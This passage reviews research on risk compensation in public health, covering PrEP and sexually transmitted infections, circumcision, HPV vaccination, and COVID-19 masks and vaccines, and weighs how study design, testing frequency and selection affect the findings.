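In *Effectiveness and safety of oral HIV preexposure prophylaxis for all populations* (2016), Fonner, Dalglish and colleagues reviewed the early research and found no sign of risk compensation, but most of their evidence came from placebo trials. In *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (2018), Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues excluded blinded trials and reviewed 17 studies of gay and bisexual men and transgender women who knew they were taking PrEP.

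In the eight studies that counted infections, the odds of having any sexually transmitted infection were 24 percent higher on PrEP, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The odds of rectal chlamydia, a better sign of sex without condoms, were 59 percent higher. Studies that finished in 2016 or later found larger increases than earlier ones. Men may have come to trust PrEP more as evidence for it grew, or the later programmes may have attracted different men.

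None of the studies found a significant rise in the share of people who ever had sex without a condom, but many programmes accepted only people who were already doing so, which left that share little room to rise. Most of the studies that asked about condoms found some other sign that people were using them less, such as more partners with whom they didn't use one.

Infection counts can rise after people start PrEP even if their behaviour doesn't change. People on PrEP usually visit a clinic every three months and have tests for other sexually transmitted infections each time. Chlamydia and gonorrhoea in the throat or rectum often cause no symptoms, so more testing finds more cases.

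Two later studies could allow for this because they had test results from before people started PrEP. *Association of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis With Incidence of Sexually Transmitted Infections* (Traeger, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2019) followed 2,981 people in Victoria, Australia, and had earlier results for 1,378 of them. *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,326 people in the region around Copenhagen. The table shows how much more common infections were among people on PrEP in these studies and in PROUD.

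| Comparison | Increase before allowing for testing | Increase after allowing for testing |
|---|---|---|
| England: PrEP at once or after a wait | 33% | 7% |
| Victoria: everyone with earlier results | 41% | 12% |
| Victoria: first-time PrEP users only | 71% | 21% |
| Copenhagen region | 115% | 35% |

The English figures are for the odds of having any infection, and the others are for infection rates. The Danish adjustment also accounts for age.

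In every row, testing accounts for at least 70 percent of the apparent increase. But correcting for the number of tests may also remove part of a real increase. Men get tested when they have symptoms or when a partner has told them about an infection, so those who take more risks will have more tests. The 7 percent rise in PROUD could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a rise of 40 percent.

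The increases in Victoria and Denmark are harder to attribute to chance, but neither study had a comparison group without PrEP, so some of the increase might have happened without it. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* notes that gay and bisexual men in the United States had been having more anal sex without condoms since the early 2000s, years before they could get PrEP.

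### Which came first?

The Danish researchers plotted infections week by week and found that the number began to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP. At least the start of the rise was therefore not risk compensation. The researchers concluded that men look for PrEP when they are already taking more risks.

In Denmark, a recent sexually transmitted infection could qualify someone for PrEP, so infections were bound to cluster in the months before people started. When von Schreeb and colleagues left out the last six months before PrEP, the adjusted increase in infections grew from 35 to 91 percent. This probably exaggerates the change, because it removes the infections that qualified some men for PrEP. A man who began taking more risks after a break-up might also have asked for PrEP for that reason, then used condoms less because he had it. The Danish figures can't separate the effect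 of PrEP from changes in behaviour that led men to seek it.

The Danish researchers also define risk compensation as behaviour that completely cancels the benefit, which is really Wilde's claim. Evidence against complete cancelling doesn't show that PrEP users behave as they did before.

### After the first year

Any increase in risk-taking on PrEP might grow as people get used to it, or fade as the novelty wears off. In Amsterdam, van den Elshout, Wijstma and colleagues (2024), in *Sexual behaviour and incidence of sexually transmitted infections*, followed 367 people for up to four years. The number of partners fell by about 14 percent a year, and the number of times people had condomless anal sex with casual partners fell by about 8 percent a year. Other sexually transmitted infections stayed common but did not increase, and only two people caught HIV.

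These yearly trends leave out the visit at which people started PrEP. At that visit, the typical participant reported having anal sex without a condom with casual partners 6 times in the previous three months. Over the following years, the typical number was 10. So people seem to have become less careful at first and then gradually more careful, although they were also getting older, and some left the study.

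To avoid the testing problem, researchers in Los Angeles tested young Black and Hispanic men every six months whether or not they were on PrEP. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (2025) reports that the men had sex without condoms with about 2.5 more partners per six months while on PrEP, but did not get gonorrhoea or chlamydia more often. PrEP users also had extra tests at clinics, and prompt treatment may have stopped them from passing infections on, so infection rates are an imperfect measure of behaviour.

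The German BRAHMS study partly supports that explanation. According to *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* (2026), men on PrEP had more rectal infections than other men, but new cases of chlamydia and gonorrhoea fell by about a quarter during a year of testing every three months.

Other results point in both directions. *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China*, a randomised trial published in 2025, suggests that men given the drug became slightly less cautious. *Risk of sexually transmitted infections among U.S. military service members* reports that men had a 79 percent lower risk of these infections while on PrEP than while off it, although the fall didn't extend to gonorrhoea in the throat or rectum. PrEP doesn't prevent these infections, so a fall that large would have required the men to become extraordinarily careful. More likely,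 the periods on and off PrEP differed in some way the study didn't fully adjust for.

In Victoria, a quarter of the participants had 76 percent of the infections, and about half had none. Having many partners or taking part in group sex predicted infection, but after the researchers adjusted for these factors, condom use no longer clearly predicted it. Extra tests and treatment for people who keep catching infections may therefore do more good than reminding everyone to use condoms.

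### When using fewer condoms is a benefit

Someone who stops using condoms while taking PrEP may be getting what he wanted from the drug, like a driver who uses a safer car to arrive sooner. He knows that PrEP protects him against HIV, which requires lifelong treatment, and he accepts a higher risk of infections that antibiotics can usually cure. Counting his behaviour only as a failure ignores what he gains from it.

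Rojas Castro and colleagues argue that research on PrEP has neglected such benefits, which include less fear and a more satisfying sex life. In interviews they describe, many people who continued on PrEP after the iPrEx trial said that they had worried constantly about HIV and now felt safe. Some had meant to stop using condoms but hadn't, which suggests that surveys of intentions, like the French one, can exaggerate how much people change their behavior.

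They also criticise a 2015 letter defending governments that had not yet provided PrEP. The letter said decision-makers needed to know more about people's "own responsibility to use a condom" and about the importance of being free from fear during sex. Rojas Castro and colleagues see this as a moral judgement about sex. They have a point, because doctors don't normally withhold a treatment to keep patients frightened. But the letter also raised the possible increase in other infections, which a health service can reasonably consider.

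The strongest reason for concern is that these infections spread to other people. A man may accept the risk of gonorrhoea for himself, but his next partner may not know about it. Gonorrhoea is also growing resistant to antibiotics, and untreated syphilis can cause lasting damage. Some PrEP users may also not understand the risk they are accepting. The report of the Chinese trial cites research in which 30 percent of users overestimated how well PrEP protected them against other infections.

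None of this is a good reason to withhold PrEP, since health services can treat the other infections directly. In 2023 Anne Luetkemeyer and colleagues reported that taking the antibiotic doxycycline soon after sex without a condom cut bacterial infections by about two thirds among men and transgender women who were on PrEP or already had HIV. Doctors still have to weigh that benefit against the risk of increasing antibiotic resistance.

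### Male circumcision

Three randomised trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda found that circumcision reduced men's risk of catching HIV from women by roughly half or more. The men knew whether they had been circumcised, so these trials left more room for risk compensation than a placebo trial does. According to Marcus and colleagues, circumcised men reported more sexual contacts than the control group in one trial, while the other two trials found no difference. One of those two also found no risk compensation during three more years of follow-up.

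The extra sexual contacts were in the South African trial, where circumcision still prevented about 60 percent of HIV infections. If the men did compensate, they lost only a small part of the benefit.

The men in these trials didn't yet know how well circumcision worked. Nelli Westercamp and colleagues later followed about 3,200 Kenyan men for two years, after health workers had begun to promote circumcision as protection against HIV. Half had chosen to be circumcised. These men came to think they were in less danger, but their behaviour did not become riskier than that of the uncircumcised men. This counts against the idea that people automatically respond to any increase in safety they notice by taking more risks. Counselling may have helped, and men who chose circumcision may have been more cautious than most.

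### The HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and causes most cervical cancer. The vaccine works best if given before people become sexually active, so many countries offer it to children aged about 11 to 13. Some parents and campaigners feared that girls would take it as permission to have sex, or would feel protected against infections it doesn't prevent.

Monica Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in 2016. None of the studies that measured behaviour, infections or pregnancies found that vaccinated people took more risks, and some found that they were more careful. Most of this apparent caution could be a selection effect, since families who arrange a vaccination may also talk to their children about contraception.

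Selection can also make vaccination appear to increase risk-taking. Anupam Jena and colleagues compared insurance records for about 21,600 vaccinated American girls with those of similar girls who weren't vaccinated. In the year before vaccination, 4.3 in 1,000 vaccinated girls had a sexually transmitted infection, against 2.8 in 1,000 of the others. In the year after, the rates were 6.8 and 4.2. Infections had risen by about the same proportion in both groups, so the vaccinated girls' higher rate after vaccination isn't evidence of risk compensation.

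Leah Smith and colleagues studied girls in Ontario, which began offering free HPV vaccination at school to girls in one school year but not to those in the year above. Eligibility depended mostly on a girl's date of birth, which has nothing to do with how cautious she is. Among about 260,000 girls, the researchers found no sign that vaccination had increased pregnancies or sexually transmitted infections.

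The evidence on HPV vaccination is among the clearest against compensation for any health measure, and it is what Hedlund's conditions would predict. Few teenagers avoid sex because they fear getting cancer decades later, so removing part of that danger gives them little reason to change their behaviour. PrEP users, by contrast, are adults who know they are at risk and often think about HIV whenever they have sex.

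### Early warnings about masks

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, officials had to give advice on masks before anyone had studied how people behaved in them. In April the World Health Organization advised caution about healthy people wearing masks in public, partly because it thought masks could create a false sense of security and lead people to neglect handwashing and physical distancing. Two months later it began to recommend fabric masks where people could not keep apart, but it still warned about a false sense of security.

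Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau challenged such warnings in the British Medical Journal that July. They cited six mask trials, covering more than 2,000 households, that also recorded handwashing. People given masks did not wash their hands less, and in two trials they said they washed them more. Three early field studies also suggested that people moved away from someone in a mask. Mantzari and colleagues concluded that fear of risk compensation was probably a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself, because that fear could delay useful measures.

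Officials had little evidence for their warning that masks would lead people to take more risks, but the evidence against it was thin too. None of the six trials was designed to test for risk compensation, and handwashing is a poor guide to whether people stand closer together. The field studies showed how other people treated someone in a mask, which may differ from how the wearer behaves.

### How close people stand

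In Berlin in the spring of 2020, Gyula Seres and colleagues had an experimenter join queues outside shops, sometimes wearing a mask and sometimes not. People stood further away when the experimenter wore the mask, whereas risk compensation would have led them to stand closer. Masks were still unusual there, so people may have thought the wearer was ill, or the mask may have reminded them of the virus.

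*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Paris in the summer of 2021, when masks had been familiar there for a year. A team member stopped a metre from a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, asked for directions and then stood still, leaving the pedestrian free to move closer or further away. In more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came between 1 and 4 cm closer when the team member wore a mask. Those who met a masked team member were also more likely to say that their risk of catching COVID-19 was low.

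Pedestrians might have leaned in because masks muffle speech and the traffic was loud. To test whether risk compensation was the explanation, the researchers had 64 people in virtual reality choose how closely to approach a character who might have an infectious disease. They approached 12 to 18 percent closer when the character wore a mask. Those who thought the mask made infection much less likely came closest, and those who thought it made no difference did not clearly change their distance. This is quite good evidence that people were reacting at least partly to the risk of infection.

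Aranguren and colleagues then calculated whether the smaller distance could cancel the mask's protection. They assumed a poor mask that only halved the chance of infection, and a person who already stood unusually close and came 15 cm closer because of the mask. Even then, the mask reduced the overall risk. This result depends on their model of how infection risk falls with distance, but with an average change of only a few centimetres, another reasonable model would be unlikely to reverse it.

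Lasse Liebst and colleagues avoided artificial conversations by studying video footage from Dutch streets in 2020, when the authorities made masks compulsory in some busy areas. They found no sign that people in masks kept less distance from others. But people can't always choose how far apart to walk on a crowded pavement, so a difference of a few centimetres could have gone unnoticed.

### What else masks might change

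People could also react to masks by going out more. Youpei Yan and colleagues used location data from American smartphones and found that people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their state required masks. They also visited restaurants more, where customers take their masks off to eat. This supports risk compensation and suggests that measuring only distance may miss the more important reaction. However, states were also reopening businesses around that time, and it is hard to separate the effect of reopening completely from that of the masks.

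Surveys are less helpful. In *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Guenther, Galizzi and Sanders (2021) asked British adults about their precautions during the first lockdown and found no evidence that people who took one precaution neglected others. But a survey taken at one time mainly shows that cautious people take several precautions. It can't show whether someone who wears a mask and stays two metres away would have stayed three metres away without the mask.

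The largest randomised test took place in Bangladesh, where Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in about 300 villages and compared them with about 300 others. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and the share of people keeping their distance rose from 24 to 29 percent. The campaign may have made people more careful by reminding them of the virus, so the extra distance wasn't necessarily a reaction to wearing a mask. But the combined effect is what matters to a government deciding whether to run such a campaign, and in this trial people became more cautious.

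### Behaviour after COVID-19 vaccination

Vaccination seemed more likely than masks to make people careless, because it was expected to offer much stronger protection and people had spent months waiting for it. In a Swedish survey experiment published in 2021, Ola Andersson and colleagues found that information about the coming vaccines made people less willing to keep their distance. Relaxing early was a mistake, because these people weren't protected yet and the prospect of a vaccine gave them more reason to hold out a little longer.

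Studies of people who had been vaccinated mostly found little change in their behaviour. Liam Wright and colleagues followed British adults through the first months of the Covid-19 vaccination programme and compared those who had been vaccinated with similar people who hadn't. The vaccinated people were not noticeably less likely to follow the pandemic rules. But they were reporting their own behaviour, and the rules still applied to everyone, which limited their freedom to behave differently.

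In 2023, John Buckell and colleagues published an analysis of data from a large British infection survey. Overall, people's own vaccination made no difference to how much they socialised or went out to work. But people did these things more as more of the population was vaccinated, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the rules. Buckell and colleagues interpreted this as risk compensation in response to other people's protection.

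That would make sense, since a person's danger depends partly on how many others can infect them. It would also explain why comparisons between vaccinated and unvaccinated people found so little difference, because both groups would have relaxed together. But vaccination spread through Britain as winter turned to spring and people grew tired of restrictions, which could also have led them to go out more. Seeing friends again was also one of the main reasons people wanted the vaccine. The extra contact was a danger mainly to those whom vaccines protected poorly, such as people with weak immune systems.
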